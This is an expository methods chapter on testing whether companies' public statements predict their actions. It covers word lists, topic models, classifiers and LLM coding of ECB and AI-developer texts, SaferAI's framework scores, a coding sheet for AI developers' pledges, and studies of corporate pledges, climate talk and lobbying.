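Researchers can have a program score each document by counting words from a list they supply, instead of having a person read it. *Which Text Matters* (Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues, 2026) used several such lists on the ECB's press conferences. One is the Loughran–McDonald dictionary, which lists positive and negative words for financial texts. Its score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total of both, so a speech with 30 positive and 10 negative words scores 0.5. Another, Syuzhet, weights each word, so a strongly negative word counts for more than a mildly negative one.

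Counting words from a list takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but it ignores most of the context. For example, "We will not release the model until tests show it is safe" and "We will release the model even if tests do not show it is safe" have opposite meanings but contain almost the same words.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) used a word list to trace OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of its website, and analysed its research publications separately. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and a program counted each concept year by year. They also read the articles and papers that mentioned ethics, to see how OpenAI used the word.

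| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of 180 research publications. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. The counts are raw totals, so part of the growth in "safety" and "risk" may be due to OpenAI publishing more.

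The row for "policy" shows how a word list can mislead. In 2017 most mentions came from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. By 2023 the word was appearing in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". The count was highest in 2017, so using it to measure interest in regulation would suggest that OpenAI was most interested that year.

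Wilfley and her colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation. Their counts cannot establish this because they did not compare OpenAI's language with its actions, which they leave to future research. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their finding that OpenAI hardly used the word "ethics".

George Washington University's press release *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) makes a similar leap. It describes a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson, who found that responsible-AI terms made up 0.004% of the words in technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The release presents this as evidence of a gap between what companies say and what they do. But engineers could spend months testing a chatbot for bias and describe the work without using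 any of those terms.

### Topic models

A topic model needs no word list. The program searches a collection of documents for words that tend to appear together. It returns a set of topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, so an article might be 60% about security and 40% about a new product. The researcher then reads the most typical words in each topic and names it.

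Wilfley and her colleagues used a related method on common two- and three-word phrases from OpenAI's texts. They used a small language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped phrases with similar numbers using a program, and named the groups themselves. Phrases keep some of the context that single words lose. For example, "policy" has a different meaning in "policy gradient", a reinforcement learning term, than in "usage policy". Groups about safety, governance, security and transparency overlapped heavily on the website but were more distinct in the research publications.

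Topic models show what a company talks about, but not what it promises. A vow to pause development and a vow never to pause would probably end up in the same topic. The results can also change if the researcher chooses a different number of topics or removes different common words beforehand. Topic models are more useful for finding passages to read, such as everything a developer has published about model releases.

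### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from sentences that a researcher has labeled by hand, often thousands of them, which patterns of words go with each label. It can then label new sentences, usually with a probability for each label. Many of these classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which already contains a good deal of information about how words are used. Researchers have adapted it to finance (FinBERT) and to companies' climate reports (ClimateBERT).

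Classifiers handle context better than word lists. *Ornithologist* (Jones, 2025), a working paper from Australia's central bank, cites a study in which BERT-based models labelled about 84% of central bank sentences correctly. However, experts must label the training sentences, and the classifier learns their mistakes along with their judgement. It may also need retraining when the subject or vocabulary changes, a drawback in a field where the meaning of "policy" changed within a few years.

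Accuracy means little without the base rate, because when commitments are rare, a program can be highly accurate without finding any of them. Researchers should also report the share of real commitments the program found (recall) and the share of sentences it marked as commitments that really were (precision).

### Large language models

A large language model can label text from written instructions, without thousands of examples. The researcher supplies a passage and a codebook, and the model returns a label and, if asked, an explanation. Bernoth's study of 13,000 ECB sentences used a language model in roughly this way.

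To gain more control over how the model reached its answer, Jones wrote decision trees for 66 topics that central bankers discuss. In one tree, the model identifies whether a passage describes inflation as a risk, suggests that officials will tolerate it, or does not mention it. The software forces the model to choose one of the listed answers before moving to the next question. At the end, the model rates the passage on a scale from dovish (favouring lower interest rates) to hawkish (favouring higher ones).

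To check the results, Jones labelled 100 paragraphs by hand. With three possible labels, Meta's Llama 3.2 agreed with the hand labels for 65% of paragraphs and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini for 54%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 38% of the time. Both were small models that could run on the bank's own computers, so larger ones might well do better. Both also had the same instructions, so the choice of model alone changed agreement by 11 percentage points. Jones followed the decision trees when labelling by hand too, so the check shows more about how well the models applied the trees than about whether the trees contain the right questions.

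Hindsight is harder to prevent when a language model rates statements than when a person does. The training data of a 2026 model may include news stories about a promise that a developer made in 2023 and broke in 2024. If a researcher uses the model to rate how firm that promise was, those stories may influence the rating, which will then seem to predict an outcome that was already in the training data. Removing names and dates helps, although a famous passage may still be recognisable. It is safer to use a model whose training data end before the actions being predicted.

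The best language models come from the companies under study, so a model used to code statements might produce more favorable codes for its own developer's statements. Researchers can test for this bias by using models from several developers and comparing each model's codes with those of human coders.

### When the choice of measure decides the result

Each of these methods comes in many versions, and two reasonable versions can give different results. Sturm and de Haan found this when they compared five teams' scores for the same ECB statements. Feldkircher and his colleagues examined the problem using 45 measures of the language in 224 months of ECB press conferences between December 2002 and June 2025. The measures covered tone, readability, complexity and length. The researchers calculated most of them separately for the prepared opening statement, the whole question-and-answer session,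 and the president's answers.

They wanted to know which measures tracked professional economists' forecasts of inflation over the coming year, from a survey taken the month after each press conference. They therefore compared the measures with what outsiders expected, rather than with what the ECB did.

With 45 measures to include or leave out, there are about 35 trillion possible models. In outline, each model has the form

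y = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₅(x₄₅) + ε

where y is the inflation forecast, α is a constant, each x is a measure of the text, and ε is whatever the model fails to explain. Each f can be a straight line or a curve. The model also has variables for the ECB's presidents and for periods of crisis.

Feldkircher and colleagues chose among the measures with spike-and-slab selection, which gives each measure an on/off switch. When the switch is off, the model holds the measure's effect very close to zero (the spike), and when it is on, the effect can take a wide range of values (the slab). Every switch starts with a 50% chance of being on. A program tries thousands of combinations, spending more time on those that fit the data well, and the share of time a switch is on gives the probability that the measure belongs in the model. The straight-line and curved parts of a measure's effect have separate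 switches, so the method can also show whether the effect levels off or reverses.

Only two of the 45 measures ended above 50%, both in linear form and both taken from the opening statement. They were Syuzhet, the general-purpose list of weighted words, and a score for hawkish and dovish language from a word list that Matthieu Picault and Thomas Renault built for the ECB. FinBERT, the most sophisticated measure of tone tested, ended at 2%.

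The researchers then repeated the analysis in the usual way, with one measure at a time. The table shows each measure's estimated effect on the inflation forecast, first alone and then with controls for presidents and crises. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of the opening statement | Alone | With controls | Probability of inclusion in the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
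| Syuzhet | −1.22* | −0.42* | 66% |
| Loughran–McDonald | −0.80* | −0.13 | 3% |
| FinBERT | −0.97* | 0.27 | 2% |
| Picault–Renault, monetary policy | 0.50* | 1.57* | 84% |
| Picault–Renault, economy | 0.47 | 0.65* | 3% |
| Reading difficulty (straight line) | −2.48* | 0.92 | 3% |

Eight of the twelve results are significant, so a researcher who tried only one measure would probably have found that the ECB's language mattered. But the explanation would have depended on the measure. A researcher who used only reading difficulty might have written a paper about the benefits of plain language, while one who used FinBERT with the controls would have reported no effect.

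Even the two successful measures lost almost all their weight when the researchers added the forecast from the survey taken the month before the press conference. That earlier forecast accounted for 95% of the variation that the model explained. The probability for the Picault–Renault monetary policy score fell from 84% to 1.5%, and Syuzhet's fell from 66% to 0.7%. The ECB's language tracked whether expected inflation was high or low, but it had no predictive power beyond the simple benchmark of the earlier survey.

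A researcher testing AI developers may have only a few dozen decisions to work with and just as many ways to score the text. With so few decisions, some measure will almost certainly appear to predict them by chance. The researcher can avoid being misled by choosing the measure before looking at the decisions, or by reporting the results for every measure they tried.

### Scores for safety frameworks

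The most detailed scoring of AI developers' promises comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Stelling and her colleagues there scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is in charge. Each area counts for a quarter of the total score.

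For each criterion, a framework could receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would use Anthropic's testing schedule, OpenAI's safety advisory group and the risk committee of G42, an Emirati company.

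Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks contain "vague commitments that make it difficult to predict company decisions". They based this on reading the frameworks and did not try to predict any decisions. Their conclusion is still plausible, because most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing development, and a company can comply with that wording whether or not it pauses. Some conditions also depend on competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, so a rival's release could change what Meta has to do.

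A low total score does not necessarily mean that a framework is vague, however, because omissions lower the score too. A framework that never mentions internal audits gets 0% on that criterion. A company could make a single precise promise, keep it every time and still score close to zero overall.

The ranking also depends on what the researchers chose to count. Without the questions about who is in charge, OpenAI would have averaged about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. The researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers matters outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores describe the frameworks as they were when assessed, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

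One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed all the scores. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it does not produce the independent pairs of scores needed to calculate kappa. The researchers accept that other people might score some passages differently, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can check them.

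Individual promises are more useful than the totals for testing whether developers do what they say. Naver, a South Korean company, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. Google DeepMind says that its safety cases, the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary". A researcher could check whether Naver or Microsoft missed an evaluation, but Google DeepMind's statement is compatible with anything the company does.

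### A coding sheet for developers' statements

A coding sheet for this kind of test can be quite short, with one row for each act that a company mentions and seven columns:

- **Speaker:** the company or person making the statement.
- **Date:** the day the statement appeared.
- **Act promised:** what the speaker says it will do or refrain from doing.
- **Condition:** anything that has to happen first.
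- **Deadline:** the last day on which the speaker can keep its word.
- **Specificity:** a score from 0 to 3, with one point for an act that an outsider would recognise, one for a deadline or condition that an outsider could check, and one for a clear scope, such as which models or systems the statement covers.
- **Type:** report, forecast, commitment or aspiration.

A report describes what the company has done or is doing, so it may be false, but later actions cannot break it. Forecasts and commitments are harder to distinguish, because companies often phrase their plans as predictions. One workable rule is to code a statement as a commitment if the company controls the act and says without hedging that it will happen. A statement that no act or omission could break is an aspiration.

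Coders should also save a copy of the page, because companies can later change its text or labels. Wilfley and her colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI had changed the label on a 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

The table applies the sheet to one sentence or pledge from each of three real documents.

| | Seoul pledge | OpenAI proposal | Cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|---|
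| Speaker | Each company that signed | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Date | May 2024 for the first 16 companies | 30 November 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Act promised | Publish a safety framework on severe risks | Not build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control | Move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography |
| Condition | None | None | None |
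| Deadline | The February 2025 summit in France | None | 30 June 2027 |
| Specificity | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Type | Commitment | Aspiration | Commitment |

The Seoul pledge is the easiest to code, but coders still need a rule for what counts as a safety framework. If any published document counts, Cohere kept the pledge, even though SaferAI scored its framework at 8%. Stelling and her colleagues list 18 companies that made the commitment, more than the 16 that signed at first, so coders also need a separate date for any company that joined later.

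The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. This promise gets its own row, with a condition and no deadline. If the two promises shared a row, a company that kept only the easy one would also get credit for the difficult one.

The second document, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, carries the names of the company, its chief executive, Altman, and its president, Brockman, so a coder can treat it as an official statement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as a call for AI companies to agree on limits together, with safeguards required before each step up. Someone coding from the headline alone might wrongly record a promise by OpenAI to limit its own models. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*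 (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

Altman and Brockman's sentence in the table comes closest to a promise. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future by building it, and they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Under the coding rules it is an aspiration, because it states a preference and gives no test for when a system counts as superintelligence or when people have lost control of it. Another coder might reasonably accept their word "commitment" and label it as one. Researchers should settle such cases in the codebook in advance, and they can rerun the test with the other label to see whether the result changes.

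The third document is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on their websites. The companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they were bringing forward their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that the weaknesses do not affect, "from several years out to the first half of 2027". Although the companies describe work in progress, they control it and give a date, so the sentence counts as a commitment. It loses a point for scope because they do not list the systems involved. They also say that "critical systems" will finish earlier, but not which systems those are or how much earlier.

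Most of the other sentences need different codes. The companies' claim that they promptly told the US government about the weaknesses is a report. Their claim to be increasing safeguards on their models is also a report, with no deadline and no measure of how much is enough. The claim that slowing research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries is a forecast about other people, so it should be left out of a test of the companies' own conduct.

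Two companies issued the same migration promise, so it takes two rows, one for each company's systems. Each row has its own outcome, but a researcher should not treat the shared wording as two independent examples of how companies choose their words. The researcher also has to decide before July 2027 which systems to check. Otherwise, a company that has moved its public website but not its internal network could count as having either kept or broken its promise.

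## What did similar tests find for companies in other fields?

A central bank makes enough scheduled decisions in 20 years for researchers to study it on its own. An ordinary company may sign one pledge or set one climate target in a decade, so researchers who test corporate statements usually compare hundreds or thousands of companies. But companies that make different statements also differ in size, wealth and line of business, and those differences can make statements seem to predict actions better or worse than they do.

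### Talking about AI and hiring for it

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, tested whether companies that tell investors about their AI investments later employ more people to work on AI. The sample covers 721 US companies from 2016 to mid-2024, with 20,135 observations, each for one company in one quarter. Li excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI in their own operations rather than sell it.

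The talk comes from earnings calls, in which managers present the latest results to investors. Li used only the managers' prepared remarks. For each year, a program found the 100 terms closest in use to "AI" and gave each one a similarity score. ChatGPT then read the passages containing those terms, and Li kept only those about current, in-house investment that required AI skills. The score for each call is:

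AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's similarity score × number of uses) / total words

If managers speak 5,000 words on a call and say "machine learning" five times, and the term's similarity score is 0.8, the call scores 100 × (5 × 0.8) / 5,000, or 0.08. More than three-quarters of the firm-quarters score zero.

Li measured deeds with employees' online résumés, counting a job as AI-related if its description contained at least one of that year's terms:

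AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs / all jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter

A company with 40 AI-related jobs out of 10,000 scores 0.4, close to the sample average of 0.39. Li rescaled both measures so that each had a standard deviation of 1, then related a company's AI jobs in each quarter to its talk in the previous eight:

walkₜ = α + β₁talkₜ₋₁ + β₂talkₜ₋₂ + … + β₈talkₜ₋₈ + controls + ε

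The coefficient β₄, for example, measures the link between AI jobs now and talk a year ago. The controls include sales, research spending, and anything that affected a whole industry in a given quarter. Li ran the regression with and without firm fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between companies. The table shows four of the eight coefficients, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level.

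| Talk this many quarters earlier | No firm fixed effects | Firm fixed effects | Firm fixed effects, before 2019 | Firm fixed effects, after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.049* | 0.002 | 0.044* | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.113* | −0.002 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.103* | −0.002 | 0.062* | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.116* | 0.003 | 0.042* | 0.002 |

Li found that companies that talked more about AI later had more AI staff. This link disappeared when Li added firm fixed effects. When a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not later have more AI staff than usual.

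### How fixed effects can remove a link

Suppose a bank and a grocery chain each hold one earnings call a year. The table shows how often each company's managers mention AI and what share of its jobs involve AI a year later.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: mentions of AI | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Bank: AI jobs a year later | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Grocer: mentions of AI | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
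| Grocer: AI jobs a year later | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

An ordinary regression on these six pairs of figures gives a slope of about 0.54, so each extra mention goes with roughly half a percentage point more AI jobs. This relationship comes entirely from the difference between the two companies. The bank talks more about AI and employs more people to work on it, perhaps because it has more data and more money.

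Firm fixed effects give each company its own constant, which is equivalent to subtracting the company's average from each of its figures. The bank's mentions become −1, +1 and 0, and its job shares become +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. To find the slope, the regression multiplies each pair and adds the products: (−1 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.1) + (0 × −0.2) = 0. The grocer's figures also give zero, so the slope is zero. The bank's mentions rose from four to six between the first two years, but its share of AI jobs did not change.

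Both regressions are correct, but they apply to forecasters with different information. Companies' talk could help someone who knew nothing else about two companies guess which one had more AI staff, but it would add nothing for someone who already had last year's staffing figures. Firm fixed effects therefore work much like a good benchmark model, though forecasters couldn't use them in real time because each company's average includes later years. Li did not run an out-of-sample test.

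### How much the AI result shows

Li's estimate of zero is fairly precise. At every lag, the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.02 percentage points in AI jobs from a one-standard-deviation rise in talk. When companies are compared with each other, a rise of the same size goes with a gain of about 0.14 points two years later. Li also tested a narrower measure of action, the hiring of people named on AI patents. More talk went with slightly less of this hiring than was usual for the company.

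However, fixed effects make measurement errors more damaging, because they remove the large, real differences between companies but leave the errors. Earnings calls and online résumés are both rough measures. A company's AI staffing also changes slowly, so its talk has little change to predict.

Li's filter also dropped plans and kept only claims about current investment, so the study does not test whether companies keep promises about AI. Its result still casts some doubt on those claims, because most people hired in one quarter will still be there the next. If the claims were accurate, unusually heavy talk should at least have coincided with unusually high staffing.

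Before 2019, talk did predict staffing even with firm fixed effects. That finding covers a short period because each observation needs eight earlier quarters of talk and the call data begin in 2016. A plausible explanation is that before AI became fashionable, few companies had a reason to discuss it unless they were working on it. Managers later had more to gain from discussing it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives' wealth depended on it least. The difference in AI staffing was less than 0.1 standard deviations.

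### One pledge, two verdicts

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a new *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The 181 chief executives who first signed the new statement committed to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and to protect the environment.

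The statement names no act that an outsider could check and sets no deadline, so researchers have to decide what would count as keeping it. Two studies used different measures and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, used violations of federal law from a database of penalties above $5,000. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, used ratings of companies' environmental and social performance by the data firm Refinitiv, and whether companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

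| Deed | Study | Signatories compared with other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation in a year | Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 21 percentage points more likely |
| Labour violation | Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 14 points more likely |
| Environmental violation | Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 11 points more likely |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue | Raghunandan and Rajgopal | Higher |
| Refinitiv ratings, 2019 | Dammann and Lawrence | Higher in six of seven categories |
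| Leaving Russia | Dammann and Lawrence | 1.8 to 1.9 points more likely |

Changing the measure of companies' actions can reverse the result. When Raghunandan and Rajgopal repeated their test using Refinitiv's overall ratings, with the same signatories and comparison group, the signatories scored higher. The contrast is sharpest for emissions, where signatories had their largest lead of the seven Refinitiv categories in 2019, yet Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that they emitted more carbon for each dollar they earned.

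Raghunandan and Rajgopal explain this with earlier research suggesting that companies get high ratings of this kind mainly by disclosing a lot. If so, a test based on ratings partly compares companies' statements with their other disclosures. Dammann and Lawrence accept that the ratings are controversial, but argue that investors use them and so benefit from anything that predicts them. That is a fair defence of using the pledge to predict ratings, but it does not show that signatories treated their workers or the environment better.

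Violations are a better measure because a government agency records them, but they cover only illegal conduct that an inspector noticed. The result also depends on the type of violation. Signatories were no more likely than their peers to pay a major settlement over wages or discrimination, or to face penalties or investor settlements over their financial reporting.

The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. The signatories are among the largest companies in their industries, and large companies have more factories and shops for inspectors to visit. Raghunandan and Rajgopal therefore compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other companies, weighted so that the group resembled the signatories in size, profitability, debt and other financial measures. A large manufacturer might count far more than a small software company, for example. The figures they report imply that about 65%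 of signatories had a violation in a given year, compared with about 14% of the other companies before weighting and 44% after it. Weighting therefore reduced the gap from around 51 percentage points to 21.

Size probably biases ratings in the opposite direction, since large companies can afford staff to write detailed reports. Dammann and Lawrence compared signatories with other US public companies of all sizes and used regression to adjust for assets, number of employees and other financial differences. This helps, but it assumes that the relationship between size and ratings used in the regression holds for the very largest companies.

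Their Russia test has a more serious weakness. The regression does not control for whether a company had business in Russia, and most of the more than 4,000 companies in the sample presumably had none. Large multinationals were more likely both to sign the statement and to have Russian operations. Leaving Russia is otherwise a good action to test, because it happened more than two years after the pledge and is hard to fake, but a better test would compare only companies that were operating there when the invasion began.

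### Vague climate commitments and rising emissions

Climate commitments are easier to test than general pledges because they concern something measurable. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues analysed 14,584 annual reports published between 2010 and 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. They trained versions of ClimateBERT to find paragraphs containing climate commitments and to separate specific ones ("We will cut emissions from our factories by 30% by 2030") from general ones ("we are committed to a greener future").

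Bingler and colleagues then measured cheap talk by comparing the amounts of precise and imprecise commitment in each report. Vagueness is only a proxy for cheap talk in the usual sense, because a company can also drop a precise target with little penalty, although outsiders are more likely to notice.

Bingler and colleagues found that companies with vaguer commitments had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. This suggests that wording can help identify companies whose emissions are rising, but the correlation does not explain why the two are linked. A company about to build three new plants, for example, has good reason to avoid a precise target, and its emissions would rise however it worded its report.

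*Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) measured how much companies talk about the climate, rather than how vaguely, and found a more encouraging link. The study covered earnings calls by 4,921 companies around the world from 2002 to 2024. The researchers estimated how much each company would be expected to discuss the climate from its standard characteristics. The rest of its climate talk, which they call discretionary, predicted later cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. This method resembles the central bank studies that add words to a benchmark, because it sets aside what the company's characteristics already explain.

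The two results are compatible. Managers who bring up the climate more often than expected may be planning to cut emissions, while those who make vague commitments in an annual report may be avoiding a target they expect to miss. Managers also have more freedom to choose their subjects on an earnings call than in an annual report.

Similar wording across companies can make such tests harder, because statements that every company makes can't show which ones will act. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, applied the same classifiers to one recent report from each of 828 US-listed companies. Larger and higher-emitting companies described slightly more commitments and specific actions than others, although the researchers had expected heavy emitters to make vaguer commitments or none. They also found that reports were much alike across industries and company sizes,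 which they attribute to imitation. With only one report per company, the study cannot show whether any company's wording predicted a change in its emissions.

### What companies say and how they lobby

A company can publicly support a cause while opposing it in private. This is usually hard to detect in the United States, because federal rules require lobbyists to report their spending but not which side they took. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, uses records from Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin, where anyone who lobbies on a bill must state a position on it. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.) The paper's main sample has 799 annual observations of 238 large companies from 2015 to 2020.

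They measured talk by counting words about environmental or social issues in each company's annual report, as a share of all the words on a list of management topics. To measure deeds, they used a program to sort bills by subject, then worked out which side of the issue each bill was on from the political leanings of its sponsors. A bill on renewable energy was treated as favourable if its sponsors were liberal and unfavourable if conservative. A company therefore counted as supporting renewable energy if it backed a Nebraska bill requiring some utilities to generate renewable power, or if it opposed another that would have halted industrial wind projects.

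About three-quarters of the positions in the records are "undecided". After interviewing lobbyists, He and colleagues concluded that this usually meant mild opposition. For instance, when a Colorado bill proposed higher registration fees for electric vehicles, Tesla opposed it and Rivian, which also makes electric vehicles, was officially undecided. The researchers ran each test twice, first leaving out the undecided positions and then counting them as opposition.

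With firm fixed effects, companies did not lobby differently on the environment when they wrote more than usual about it, however the researchers treated undecided positions. When companies wrote more about social issues, their lobbying supported those causes less, but this link appeared only when undecided positions counted as opposition. The drop in support is significant at the 5% level, and a matching rise in opposition only at the 10% level. He and colleagues estimated eight such links, so one could easily have reached the 5% level by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that companies talk about social causes to cover for lobbying against them. They are stronger evidence that companies' talk is a poor guide to their lobbying, although a sample of this size could miss a modest link.

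Companies' public statements matched their lobbying more closely when their boards had formal policies for overseeing political activity. Those policies may make managers more consistent, or companies that already care about consistency may be more likely to adopt them. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect, since pressure from activist shareholders, for example, could change a company's public messages, board policies and lobbying all at once. A researcher using AI developers' lobbying records would face the same difficulty in finding out which side the developers took.

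### Selection, and why a pledge can predict without changing anything

Companies decide for themselves whether to sign a pledge, so signing can reveal something about a company even if the pledge doesn't change its behaviour. Suppose 50 careful companies each have a 10% chance of breaking an environmental law in any year, and 50 careless companies each have a 50% chance. Forty of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones sign a voluntary pledge, and none of them change their behaviour as a result.

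Of the 50 signatories, about nine (18%) will break the law in a given year, four of them careful companies and five careless. Of the 50 others, about 21 (42%) will. Signing therefore predicts better conduct, but making every company sign would prevent no violations. Signing would also no longer help distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

Selection can also work in reverse. If 40 careless companies sign to improve their image and only 10 careful ones sign, signatories will break the law 42% of the time and non-signatories 18%. The pledge is just as useful to a forecaster, but signing now predicts a higher chance of breaking the law.

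These two cases roughly match the rival interpretations of the Business Roundtable statement. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing is riskier for chief executives who do not mean it, because they are more likely to act against the statement and be publicly shamed for it. Those who share its values should therefore be more willing to sign. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that companies with poor records may have signed to distract regulators, although they say they cannot test this. They also cite Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita's earlier finding that hardly any of the chief executives asked their boards for approval, which suggests that few companies saw signing as a change of strategy.

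To find out whether signing changed anything, a researcher needs to compare the same companies before and after. In simplified form, Raghunandan and Rajgopal's regression is:

violation = β₀ + β₁ × signatory + β₂ × (signatory × after) + controls + ε

Here "signatory" is 1 for companies that signed and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 in 2020 and 0 in 2018. The coefficient β₁ is the gap between the two groups before the pledge, and β₂ is how much that gap changed afterwards. If violations fell from 65% to 60% among signatories and from 44% to 39% among the other companies, β₁ would be 21 points and β₂ would be zero, because both groups improved by the same amount.

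Raghunandan and Rajgopal found a large β₁ and no significant β₂, whether they compared single years or two-year periods before and after the pledge. Companies that signed had more violations, but signing apparently did not change how many they had. The timing weakens the test, however, because the pandemic disrupted business in 2020 and companies may need longer to change how they treat their workers.

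Dammann and Lawrence also tested whether signatories' Refinitiv ratings rose faster than other companies' between 2019 and 2021. The ratings rose faster in two of seven categories, workforce and community, but the workforce result did not hold up well in further checks. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the signatories' lead in Refinitiv's overall rating narrowed. Even on the measure most favourable to the pledge, the evidence that signatories differed from other companies is much stronger than the evidence that signing made them improve.

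A before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the pledge, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. But a company might sign because it has already decided to reform, and would then improve even if the pledge did nothing. Firm fixed effects do not solve this, because they remove only the effects of things that stay the same about a company, such as its industry. They do not remove the effect of a new chief executive who starts talking about AI and hiring people to work on it in the same year.

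Bingler and colleagues found that companies involved in voluntary climate disclosure made vaguer commitments, while those that climate initiatives had targeted for direct engagement made more precise ones. Companies choose whether to disclose voluntarily, but the initiatives choose which companies to target, and they may have picked ones that seemed ready to change. A better test would use companies that were pressured to make a promise for reasons unrelated to their own plans. For example, if the initiatives had chosen at random from a list of similar companies, and those they approached later had lower emissions than the rest, that would be good evidence that the pressure had worked.

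## Which deeds of AI developers can outsiders observe, and in what records?

The tests on other companies worked because outsiders had recorded what the companies did. Inspectors logged violations, and state governments logged lobbying positions. Fewer such records exist for AI developers. Outsiders can check many of the developers' promises only against what the developers themselves publish, and those publications are also public statements.

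For every deed, a researcher should note who recorded it and whether they could have known about it without the company's help. An incident that a government laboratory sees in its own tests meets this standard, while one that a developer finds in its own logs does not, though outsiders can independently record when the developer announced it.

| Deed | Record and who produces it | Coverage | Statement it can test | Main defect |
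|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model, with or without a safety report | Developer's announcements and reports | Most major models since 2023 | "We will publish a report with each release" | Release dates are ambiguous |
| Changing a policy | Web archives, campaign groups | Safety frameworks since 2023 | "We will explain any changes" | Archives miss days or weeks |
| Lobbying and political spending | Reports to the US Congress and election regulator | Quarterly for lobbying | "We support regulation" | No record of which side the company took |
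| Commenting on proposed rules | US agencies' online dockets | One file per proposal | The same | Trade associations may speak for the company |
| Hiring and losing staff | Job posts, online résumés, farewell posts | Continuous but patchy | "We are expanding our safety team" | Job titles are vague |
| Publishing safety research | Developer's website, journals, preprint sites | Continuous | "We will share what we learn" | The company chooses what to publish |
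| Giving testers access | Testers' reports, safety reports, the press | Selected models since 2023 | "Outsiders will test our models" | Terms are often confidential |
| Disclosing an incident | Developers, victims, testers | Mostly since mid-2026 | "We will report problems promptly" | Undisclosed incidents are missing |
| Conduct described in legal files | Courts, regulators, parliaments | Only disputed conduct | Claims about safeguards | Allegations come from one side |
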